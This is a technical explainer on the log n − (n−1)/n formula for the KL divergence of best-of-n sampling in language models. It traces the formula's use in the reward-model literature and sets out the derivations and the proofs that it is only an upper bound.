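# The log n formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, and its corrections

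## What the formula measures and who has used it

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking, improves a language model's answers without further training. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer. The formula log n − (n−1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the model's original distribution, though a number of papers since 2020 have given it as the exact value. The actual divergence may be close to the bound or far below it, depending on the model, the prompt and the reward function.

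### Sampling, reward and divergence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw decides which comes next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so for a given prompt x the model amounts to a probability distribution over all the responses y that it could write. This distribution is the reference policy, π_ref. ("Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.)

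The scorer is usually a reward model, a second neural network that maps a prompt x and a response y to a single number, the reward r(x, y). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on pairs of summaries that people had compared, so that the difference between two rewards predicts the log odds that a person will prefer the first summary to the second. A fixed rule can also score responses, and the same team ran best-of-n with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

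Best-of-n draws n responses independently from π_ref and returns the one with the highest reward. The distribution of the returned response is the best-of-n policy, π^(n). At n = 1 it is π_ref, and as n grows it shifts towards responses with high rewards. Only the order of the rewards matters, so applying an increasing function to every reward, such as cubing it, doesn't change which response is returned.

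The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far π^(n) has moved from π_ref. For one prompt it is

D_n = Σ_y π^(n)(y|x) · log [ π^(n)(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The KL divergence is the average, over the responses best-of-n might return, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under best-of-n than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and this report always measures it from best-of-n to the reference policy.

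In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post that OpenAI published in 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao give the example of drawing responses until one lands in a chosen set, then returning that response. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so it is larger when the selection is stricter: 2.3 nats if the set holds a tenth of the probability and 4.6 if it holds a hundredth.

The main reason to report the divergence from the starting model is that it is the usual measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized, which is needed to say when further optimization starts to do harm. A reward model only approximates what people want, so selecting too hard for high scores eventually makes the outputs worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of policies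 increasingly strongly against one reward model. Human judges at first liked the summaries better, then worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small divergence is preferred because it implies that the capabilities of the reference policy remain largely intact. Papers that compare ways of improving a model therefore plot reward against divergence, and favour the method that gains more reward for the same divergence. To get a single number, they compute the divergence for each prompt and average over the prompts.

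### Why nobody can simply read the divergence off

For a model that has gone through reinforcement learning the measurement is routine. The trained network and the original network each give a probability for any response, so one samples from the trained network and averages the log ratio. Best-of-n has no network of its own. The model still supplies π_ref(y|x), but nothing supplies π^(n)(y|x) directly. When no two responses tie, as Beirami and colleagues show, it equals

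π^(n)(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw from the reference policy earns a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that it earns a strictly lower one. The best of n draws scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(y)^n. Taking away the cases in which all n score strictly lower leaves those in which y wins.

The probability of returning y depends on how y ranks against the other responses, as well as on the model's own probability for y. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and n is 4. If the reward model scores the rarer answer higher, best-of-4 returns it if at least one of the four draws produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. If the reward model scores it lower, best-of-4 returns it only if all four draws produce it, which has probability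 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

The exact KL divergence is easy to calculate when there are only two possible answers, but infeasible to calculate for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²²⁵ different strings of 48 tokens, the maximum length in the summarization work of Stiennon et al., and an exact calculation would have to rank every string to which the model gives any probability.

### The formula

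The log n formula avoids all this work:

K_n = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | log n | K_n (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |

The middle column shows a first guess, log n. Best-of-n roughly picks from the top 1/n of the distribution, and sampling only from that top 1/n would give a divergence of exactly log n nats. But the best of n draws often falls below the top 1/n, so the formula gives a lower value, and the gap approaches 1 nat as n grows. Past the first few values of n, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so large divergences require many samples. By the formula, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt.

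The formula depends only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the reward. A researcher can therefore fill in the horizontal axis of a plot before generating any text, and averaging over prompts changes nothing because every prompt has the same value. But the true divergence can depend on the model and the prompt. If a model always answers a certain prompt with the same word, best-of-n also returns that word, so the true divergence is zero for every n, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The formula can still be exact in an idealized case, because the selection uses only ranks, and ranks behave the same way for every continuous distribution of rewards.

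### From a footnote to an axis

Beirami and colleagues list six works that state the formula as an equality. The oldest is the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, who drew N summaries from a model trained on human-written examples, kept the one with the highest reward, and used some of the results to train later reward models. An appendix lists the divergences of these best-of-N policies: 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for 64, 3.9 for 128, 4.5 for 256 and 5.2 for 512. The entries for 128 and 256 are the same whether the reward model had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, because they were calculated with the formula, which depends only on N. In a footnote to a later appendix, Stiennon and colleagues propose the divergence "as a distance metric" and give the formula without a derivation.

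The footnote belongs to a comparison with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the team's main results. At equal average reward, human judges found the best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies were farther from the starting model. The two final PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats from it. If the formula overestimated the best-of-N distance, the true gap was larger than reported. The sampling temperature complicates the comparison more. The team drew its best-of-N summaries at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and K_n measures the distance from the distribution that supplied the draws. The distance from the same network at the ordinary temperature of 1 could be larger.

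*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered with references. It used best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 with models of increasing size. Judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Against the same model without selection, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons, while a version trained by reinforcement learning won 58%. The paper reports divergences between 6.8 and about 12 nats for its reinforcement learning runs, but for best-of-n it gives only n and does not use the formula.

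Later work took from it an efficient way to estimate the other axis, the average reward. One draws N ≥ n responses and averages the reward of the best response over every subset of size n. The response of rank i, counting from the worst, gets the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), which is the share of subsets in which it is the best. The same N responses can be used for every n up to N.

Hilton and Gao's post of April 2022 presented this estimator together with the log n formula. Used together, they give a curve of reward against divergence from one batch of samples. Hilton and Gao call the formula exact provided that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. A language model's distribution over responses consists entirely of point masses, so for text the formula could at best be a good approximation. Beirami and colleagues point out that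 this requires every response to be so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, an assumption they describe as implicit in the post's derivation. That description is fair for language models, though careful readers could have inferred from the condition on point masses that the formula might not be exact for text.

Later work left out the condition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and tracked the gold reward while optimizing against the proxies. For best-of-n they computed the divergence "analytically", citing the appendix of the summarization paper. They fitted a curve to results up to n = 1,000 (K_n ≈ 6 nats) and then tested its prediction at n = 60,000 (K_n ≈ 10 nats). They also found that reinforcement learning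 needs far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, and warned against using divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. This warning would hold even if every divergence were exact.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same axis in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where they tested whether combining several reward models prevents the late fall in true reward. They took best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which they give as roughly 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. They describe the divergence as "defined analytically as a function of n", and on that reading the horizontal axis is a relabelling of n. Their comparisons between reward models at the same n hold whatever the true divergence was, but the labels in nats do not measure how far the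 outputs had moved. The remaining two of the six papers, by Go and colleagues and by Scheurer and colleagues, also date from 2023.

Beirami and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research released the correction in January 2024, in the first version of a paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning published in 2025. For every prompt and every n, K_n is an upper bound on the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy, but does not always equal it. The same is true for the average over any set of prompts.

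Within months, Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derived the bound by a different method and extended it to other measures of distance.

Experimental work can state the formula as an upper bound and still reason as if it were exact. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which runs best-of-n against several reward models, gives the divergence as "at most" log n − (n−1)/n and infers that all reward models face the same optimization pressure at a given n. If pressure means divergence, that inference requires the formula to be exact, because divergences with the same upper bound can differ. With the two answers of probability 0.8 and 0.2 and n = 4, a reward model that favours the rarer answer produces a divergence of 0.36 nats and one that favours the more common answer produces 0.21, while the bound K_4 is 0.64 for both.

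## Deriving the formula when no two responses tie

The log n formula is exact in the idealized case where neither the responses nor their rewards have point masses, so two draws never repeat a response or tie in reward. The derivation shows why the formula depends only on n.

### From responses to quantiles

For a given prompt, the quantile u = F(y) of a response y is the fraction of draws from the reference policy whose reward is no higher than y's. Because no two responses tie, each quantile identifies a single response. Relabelling responses by their quantiles leaves every ratio of probabilities unchanged, so the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over quantiles.

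The quantile of a single draw is uniform on [0, 1]. For example, a draw has a quantile of at most 0.3 exactly when it belongs to the worst-scoring 30% of the distribution, which happens 30% of the time. Statisticians call this step the probability integral transformation.

Best-of-n makes n such draws and keeps the one with the highest quantile, U. As before, U is at most t only if all n quantiles are, which has probability tⁿ. The derivative of tⁿ gives the density of U, meaning the probability per unit of quantile:

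density of U at u = n·u^(n−1).

At n = 1 the density is flat. As n grows it piles up near u = 1.

Under the reference policy the density of the quantile is 1 everywhere. Dividing one density by the other shows how many times likelier best-of-n makes a response at quantile u:

π^(n)(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = n·u^(n−1).

This agrees with the exact probability for a discrete model, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. If y has a tiny probability p, then F⁻(y) = u − p, so this probability is uⁿ − (u − p)ⁿ, which is approximately n·u^(n−1)·p. The continuous case is the limit in which every p shrinks to zero.

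### Averaging the log ratio

The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. The KL divergence is its average over the responses that best-of-n returns:

D_n = log n + (n−1)·E[log U].

Only E[log U] remains, and integration by parts gives it:

E[log U] = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = [uⁿ·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

The bracket is zero at the upper end because log 1 = 0. It is also zero at the lower end, because uⁿ shrinks faster than log u falls towards minus infinity. Substituting −1/n gives

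D_n = log n − (n−1)/n = K_n.

The proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* uses exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. It compares the largest of n exponential draws with a single draw, and substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) gives the integral above. Any other continuous distribution would work equally well.

### What the two terms mean

Since u is at most 1, the ratio n·u^(n−1) is at most n. The same bound follows without calculus, because best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single draw does. The log ratio is therefore at most log n, and it reaches log n only for a response at the top of the ranking, where u = 1.

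The second term, (n−1)/n, is the average amount by which the log ratio falls short of this maximum. Call the shortfall S = −(n−1)·log U. It exceeds a value s exactly when U is below e^(−s/(n−1)), so

P(S > s) = (e^(−s/(n−1)))ⁿ = e^(−s·n/(n−1)).

The log ratio of a returned response is log n minus an exponential random variable with mean (n−1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean. For every n, the log ratio therefore has a standard deviation below 1 nat, and the probability that it falls more than 3 nats below log n is less than 5%.

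The formula differs from the first guess of log n by the shortfall. That guess treats selection as a draw from the top 1/n of the distribution, but the best of n draws misses the top 1/n with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 36% at n = 16 and approaches 37% for large n.

### The case n = 16

For n = 16 the ratio is 16·u¹⁵. At the 99th percentile, 0.99¹⁵ is about 0.860, so the ratio is about 13.8. At the median, 0.5¹⁵ is 1/32,768, so the ratio is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. Best-of-16 almost never returns a median response, because the other 15 draws would all have to score lower.

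| Quantile u | Ratio 16·u¹⁵ | Log ratio (nats) | Chance that best-of-16 returns a response at or below u |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | −7.62 | 0.0015% |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | −1.54 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 2.00 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 13.8 | 2.62 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 2.76 | 98% |

When n = 16, the maximum log ratio is log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats. The log ratio falls below this maximum by 15/16 ≈ 0.94 nats on average, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats. A response at about the 94th percentile has a log ratio equal to the divergence.

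The ratio equals 1 at u = 16^(−1/15) ≈ 0.83. Responses above that point hold 17% of the probability under the reference policy and 95% under best-of-16. In the remaining 5% of cases, best-of-16 returns a response that is more likely under the reference policy, so the log ratio is negative. Selection moves 78% of the probability (95% minus 17%). This is the total variation distance between the two policies, another measure of how far apart they are. It comes from the same density n·u^(n−1) and, like the KL divergence, depends only on n in the continuous case.

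### Why the reward's scale and shape drop out

Repeating the calculation with the rewards themselves shows why the KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward function. Let f be the density of the reward under the reference policy, and let F(r) be the probability of a reward no higher than r. The best of n rewards has density n·F(r)^(n−1)·f(r). Dividing by f(r) leaves n·F(r)^(n−1), which depends on the reward only through its quantile, F(r). For a given n, the KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore the same whether a reward model's scores follow a bell curve or have a long upper tail.

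Unlike the KL divergence, the average reward of the selected response depends on the shape of the reward distribution. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, write this average as the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1), where Q(u) is the reward at quantile u and n·u^(n−1) is the same weight as before. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning can improve an image generator's typical output and still make it worse under best-of-n. On GenEval2, which tests whether images contain the requested combinations of objects, the base model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 0.18 with one sample per prompt, and a version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 0.24. With the best of 128 samples, the base model scored 0.69 and the trained one 0.67. Training had raised most of the reward quantiles but lowered the highest ones, where best-of-128 puts nearly all its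 weight. For both models, the formula gives a KL divergence of 3.86 nats between best-of-128 and the model that supplied the samples.

Unlike best-of-n, a policy that maximizes average reward at a fixed divergence uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(β·r), where β sets the strength of the optimization. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n coincides with this optimal policy only if the rewards have a maximum b and F(r) = exp(β(r − b)/(n−1)) below it. In that case u^(n−1) is proportional to exp(β·r), so the two policies reweight responses identically. With any other distribution of rewards, an optimal policy at the same divergence earns a higher average reward than best-of-n.

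### The same result in the statistics of ranked samples

Statisticians had the essential result well before anyone applied it to language models. If one sorts n independent draws from lowest to highest, the i-th value is called the i-th order statistic. Best-of-n returns the response whose reward is the n-th order statistic. In *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) showed that the KL divergence between an order statistic and the distribution the draws came from is "distribution free". This means it is the same for every continuous distribution, so one can compute it from uniform draws. They proved this mainly with the probability integral transformation.

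They also found a closed expression for the entropy of the i-th order statistic of n uniform draws, and the divergence is minus this entropy. Jafari Jozani and Ahmadi (2013), in *On Uncertainty and Information Properties Of Ranked Set Samples*, reproduce the expression:

H(U₍ᵢ₎) = log B(i, n−i+1) − (i−1)·[ψ(i) − ψ(n+1)] − (n−i)·[ψ(n−i+1) − ψ(n+1)].

Here B is the beta function and ψ is the digamma function, which satisfies ψ(n+1) − ψ(n) = 1/n. For the maximum, i = n, so B(n, 1) = 1/n and the first term is −log n. The second term is (n−1)/n, and the third is zero. The entropy is −log n + (n−1)/n, and changing its sign gives K_n. The formula is thus a special case of a result that appeared 16 years before Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote.

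Jafari Jozani and Ahmadi were studying ranked set sampling, a survey method for units that are easy to rank but hard to measure. A researcher draws a small set of units, ranks them by eye or with an auxiliary variable, and measures only the unit at a chosen rank. Best-of-n similarly draws a set of responses, ranks them, and always keeps the top one.

The general expression also gives the divergence for other ranks. With n = 16, always returning the second-best response gives a divergence of 1.29 nats, against 1.84 for the best. Returning the eighth-best still gives 0.72, because picking from the middle removes most of the very good and very bad responses. Salmasi and Yari (2015) extend the distribution-free result to a wider family of ranked data in *Information Properties of Generalized Order Statistics and Renyie Information*, and note that the middle order statistic is the closest to the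 original distribution. The divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution, not whether it improves the responses, so always returning the worst of 16 gives the same 1.84 nats as always returning the best.

### The assumptions

The derivation uses three assumptions.

1. The n draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Without this, the probability that all n quantiles fall below t need not be tⁿ. Asking the model to make each response different from the earlier ones breaks the assumption, as does discarding duplicates and drawing again.
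2. The reward is deterministic, so a response gets the same score every time. Otherwise it has no fixed quantile. A language model that acts as a judge and samples its verdicts can score one response differently on two occasions.
3. The reward has a continuous distribution under the reference policy. This makes the quantile of a single draw exactly uniform, and it rules out both ties between different responses and repeats of the same response. A grader that only marks answers right or wrong violates it for every prompt.

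The equality theorem in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also requires the distribution function of the reward to be strictly increasing, which excludes gaps in the range of rewards. The argument above holds without this condition, because no draw lands in a gap.

A researcher can satisfy the first two assumptions by sampling independently and using a fixed reward model. The third always fails for text because every possible response has positive probability, and K_n is then an upper bound on the divergence.

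## Proving that the formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues disprove the equality with a model that has no prompt and only two responses. The two are equally likely, like the sides of a coin, and one earns a higher reward than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Averaging the log ratio over the two responses gives the true divergence:

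D_n = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ).

Here h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in nats about whether an event of probability p occurs. It is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals log 2, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| n | True divergence D_n (nats) | Formula K_n (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.84 |
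| 64 | 0.693 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.91 |

At n = 16, best-of-n returns the worse response about once in 65,536 times, so further draws barely change the policy. D_n never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693, the divergence of a policy that always returns the better response, while K_n grows without limit. From n = 5 onwards, K_n is larger than the divergence of any policy over these two responses.

Theorem 3.1 of the same paper proves that D_n ≤ K_n for every model, every prompt and every n. The formula can therefore be too high, as in the counterexample, but never too low.

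### Responses as intervals

The proof starts from the exact probability of a response under best-of-n,

π^(n)(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues assume that the model has finitely many possible responses to a prompt and that no two of them have the same reward. As before, F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. Because no other response ties with y, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of y itself, π_ref(y|x).

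Their derivation of this formula also gives a way to picture the bound. They sort the responses from lowest to highest reward and lay them end to end from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its probability. Response y then occupies the interval from F⁻(y) to F(y). Sampling from the reference policy is equivalent to picking a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the response whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n such numbers and returns the response whose interval contains the largest. The largest number is at most t with probability tⁿ, so it lands in y's interval with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

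In the discrete case, each response has an interval of quantiles instead of the single quantile of the continuous case. Each draw therefore comes with a random number that locates it within the interval, which is not observed but is needed for the proof.

Another example in the paper has three responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. With n = 4 the formula gives these values:

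| Response | Interval | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 1.08 |
| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.44 |

The true divergence is 0.45 nats, against 0.64 by the log n formula.

Beirami and colleagues point out that F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ also defines a policy when n is not a whole number. It isn't obvious how to sample from "best-of-2.5", but work on distillation, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, uses this extension. The proof below works for any real n ≥ 1, so the bound covers these policies too.

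### Averaging lowers the divergence

The ratio of y's two probabilities is

[F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ] / [F(y) − F⁻(y)].

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response y by the average height of the curve n·v^(n−1) over y's interval. This curve is the density of the best quantile in the continuous case. In the three-response example, it rises from 0.11 to 2.92 across the middle response's interval, with an average height of 1.08. In a continuous model, best-of-n could make the upper part of that interval more likely and the lower part less likely, but with a single response there, it can only multiply the probability of the whole interval by 1.08. The discrete case therefore replaces the smooth curve with a step function that has one step per response.

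To compare the divergences, write φ(t) = t·log t. The true divergence is the sum over responses of π_ref(y|x)·φ(ratio of y), and K_n is the integral of φ(n·v^(n−1)) from 0 to 1. The function φ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality states that the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Applied to y's interval, it gives

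π_ref(y|x)·φ(ratio of y) ≤ ∫ φ(n·v^(n−1)) dv, with the integral running from F⁻(y) to F(y).

Summed over all responses, the left sides of these inequalities add up to D_n. The intervals cover the line from 0 to 1 without overlapping, so the right sides add up to K_n. This proves D_n ≤ K_n.

For the three responses and n = 4, the two sides are as follows:

| Response | Contribution to D_4 | Contribution to K_4 | Difference |
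|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst | −0.029 | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Middle | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
| Best | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.445 | 0.636 | 0.191 |

The middle response accounts for almost all of the gap. The curve rises 27-fold across that response's wide interval, so a single average approximates the curve poorly there. Over the best response's interval, the curve rises only from 2.92 to 4.

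By the same reasoning, splitting a model's responses into less likely variants with slightly different rewards brings the divergence closer to the bound. If each side of the coin splits into two equally likely variants, the divergence at n = 4 rises from 0.46 to 0.59 nats, compared with a bound of 0.64, because a step function with four steps approximates the curve more closely than one with two.

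### An exact expression for the gap

Beirami and colleagues prove a lemma that calculates the difference for each response, without naming Jensen's inequality. The difference equals a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it can't be negative. This expression can be derived from the chain rule for KL divergence.

By the chain rule, the divergence between two distributions over a pair of quantities equals the divergence in the first quantity plus the expected divergence in the second given the first. Here the pair is the winning random number U and the response Y whose interval contains U. Either one can be the first quantity, so there are two ways to split the pair's divergence.

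- Starting with U, the divergence is K_n, because U has density n·u^(n−1) under best-of-n and is uniform under the reference policy. U determines Y by the same rule under both policies, so nothing remains.
- Starting with Y, the divergence is D_n, and the divergence remaining in U must make up the rest.

Both splits have the same total, so

G_n = K_n − D_n = E[ KL( U given y under best-of-n ‖ U given y under the reference policy ) ],

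where the average runs over responses y from best-of-n. The gap is the expected divergence that remains in the quantile once one knows the response.

Under the reference policy, U given y is uniform over y's interval. Under best-of-n, U is the largest of n numbers, so it is skewed towards the upper end of the interval. For example, if best-of-4 returns the better side of the coin, the winning number lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.83, compared with 0.75 for a single draw that lands on the better side. This difference contributes to K_n, but it can't be detected from the returned response.

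The divergences that remain in the three-response example are 0.64 nats for the worst response, 0.28 for the middle one and 0.004 for the best. The first equals K_4 because the worst response's interval starts at 0, and the curve over that interval has the same shape as over the whole line, at a smaller scale. But best-of-4 returns the worst response less than 1% of the time, so its divergence adds little to the average.

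The lemma also gives each response's share of the gap in closed form. With a = F⁻(y) and b = F(y), it is

(bⁿ − aⁿ)·log[ n(b − a)/(bⁿ − aⁿ) ] + (n−1)·(bⁿ·log b − aⁿ·log a) − ((n−1)/n)·(bⁿ − aⁿ),

where aⁿ·log a counts as zero if a = 0. Anyone who knew the probability and rank of every response could calculate the gap exactly. For real text nobody does, but the expression still shows what matters: how wide the intervals are for the responses that best-of-n actually returns. If these responses are all improbable, the gap is small, and if the best response is common, the gap can grow without limit, as it does for the coin.

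### The proof by data processing

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives the bound from the data processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same channel cannot increase the KL divergence between them. A channel is any rule, deterministic or random, that turns one quantity into another. For instance, if one records only the length of each response, the divergence between the two distributions of lengths can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions of full responses. The inequality follows from the chain rule, as the gap identity does. The input and output together have the same divergence as the input alone, and the output's divergence is only part of that total.

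Mroueh applies the inequality to exponential random variables with mean 1. The argument has four steps.

1. Let T(x) be the reward at quantile 1 − e^(−x) of the reference policy's reward distribution. If E is an exponential variable, then 1 − e^(−E) is uniform, so T(E) has the same distribution as the reward of a single response.
2. T never decreases, so it preserves order. The largest of n exponential variables, E_max, therefore turns into the largest of n rewards. Mroueh takes this step from a 1953 paper on order statistics by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.
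3. E_max and E pass through the same function T. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the best reward and a single reward is at most the divergence between E_max and E, which is K_n.
4. A second channel turns rewards back into responses, and this can't increase the divergence either.

Written as a chain:

D_n ≤ KL(best reward ‖ single reward) ≤ KL(E_max ‖ E) = K_n.

The fourth step needs a channel that works for both policies. If no two responses tie, the channel returns the response that has the given reward. If some tie, Mroueh assumes that a single random rule for converting rewards into responses reproduces the response distributions of both policies. This assumption holds whenever best-of-n breaks ties without regard to content, say by returning whichever tied response it drew first, because both policies then return the tied responses at any given reward in the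 same proportions.

A rule that prefers the shortest of the tied responses would violate this assumption, because among responses with equal reward, best-of-n would return short ones more often than the reference policy does. The bound still holds if the rule breaks every tie, because the reward and the rule together then rank all responses, and the interval proof applies to that ranking.

Mroueh's data processing proof and the interval proof discard the same information. For a discrete model, T is a step function that gives the same reward to every x on one step, and each step corresponds to the quantile interval of one response, or of several if they tie. The interval proof gives the exact size of the loss, while Mroueh's proof handles ties and extends easily to other divergences. A version that Mroueh wrote with Apoorva Nitsure appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in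 2025, and the abstract for its presentation at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes the same reduction to exponential variables.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs still assume independent draws and a deterministic reward, but they no longer need a continuous distribution of rewards, which text never has.

The papers disagree about how restrictive the remaining conditions are. Beirami and colleagues call theirs "fairly non-restrictive". Mroueh says the condition that no rewards tie is strong and usually not met in practice. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes Beirami and colleagues' bound as requiring a one-to-one reward and a finite output space.

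Assuming a finite output space doesn't limit the proof. Any model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, and even without a maximum, the proof still works because the intervals of all possible strings fill the line from 0 to 1. The no-ties condition does limit the proof, since right-or-wrong graders produce ties. Mroueh's argument extends the bound to tied rewards, so a researcher using such a grader can still treat K_n as an upper bound.

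### When equality holds

The gap identity also shows when the formula is exact. The gap is zero only if no divergence remains inside any interval that best-of-n can hit. For n ≥ 2, the curve n·v^(n−1) rises across every interval of positive length, so some divergence always remains. With distinct rewards, a single response of positive probability therefore makes D_n strictly smaller than K_n. This means the formula is never exact for a language model when n ≥ 2.

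Besides its conditions on the reward distribution, Mroueh's equality theorem requires a one-to-one reward and an infinite response space. An infinite space would not be enough on its own. For example, the set of all finite strings is infinite but countable, so any distribution over it gives some string a positive probability.

The one-to-one condition is stricter than necessary. The reward is a function of the response, so the data processing inequality also implies that the divergence between the best reward and a single reward can't exceed D_n. Together with step 4, this means that the two are equal, provided that ties are broken blindly. The formula is then exact whenever no single reward has positive probability. An image generator with continuous outputs could satisfy this even if many different images shared each score.

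For a fixed n, the gap disappears as every response becomes less probable, so language models can still come close to equality. Balasundaram and Rameshwar measure a similar convergence between best-of-n and the policy with the highest average reward for its divergence. They start from a continuous case with a uniform distribution, where the two policies are identical. When they keep the reward but replace the uniform distribution with d equally likely responses, the policies differ, and for n ≥ 4 the divergence between them is approximately n/(8(n−2)·d²). At n = 16 and d = 100, that is about 0.00001 nats.

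### Using the bound without equality

Some arguments need only an upper bound. In their main result, Balasundaram and Rameshwar compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning whose divergence is limited to δ nats per token, or mδ for a response of m tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), so that log n equals this limit. Since D_n ≤ K_n ≤ log n, best-of-n stays within the limit for any model and any reward.

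They then show that the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy with that budget, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The result assumes that the tokens form a Markov chain, so each depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text, and that the reward is a sum of terms for neighbouring positions. An earlier result covered only independent tokens. The theorem describes limiting behaviour more than it offers a practical method, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens already requires about 22,000 samples.

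This use of the formula is sound however large the gap is, because the argument only needs a guarantee that best-of-n doesn't move the policy too far. But treating K_n as the distance that a particular policy has moved can overstate that distance, by more than eightfold for the coin at n = 1,000.

### Bounds on other divergences

The averaging argument used only one property of φ, its convexity. It therefore works for every f-divergence, a family of measures that each have the form

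Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·f( π^(n)(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t·log t gives the KL divergence. For any other choice, the bound is the integral of f(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1. Mroueh obtains this integral from the data processing inequality, which holds for all f-divergences, and evaluates it for the common ones. The last column below gives the true values for the coin.

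| Measure | f(t) | Upper bound | Bound at n = 16 | Coin at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| KL divergence | t·log t | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| KL in the reverse direction | −log t | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 | 4.85 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 | 1.00 |
| Total variation | ½·abs(t − 1) | n^(−1/(n−1))·(1 − 1/n) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
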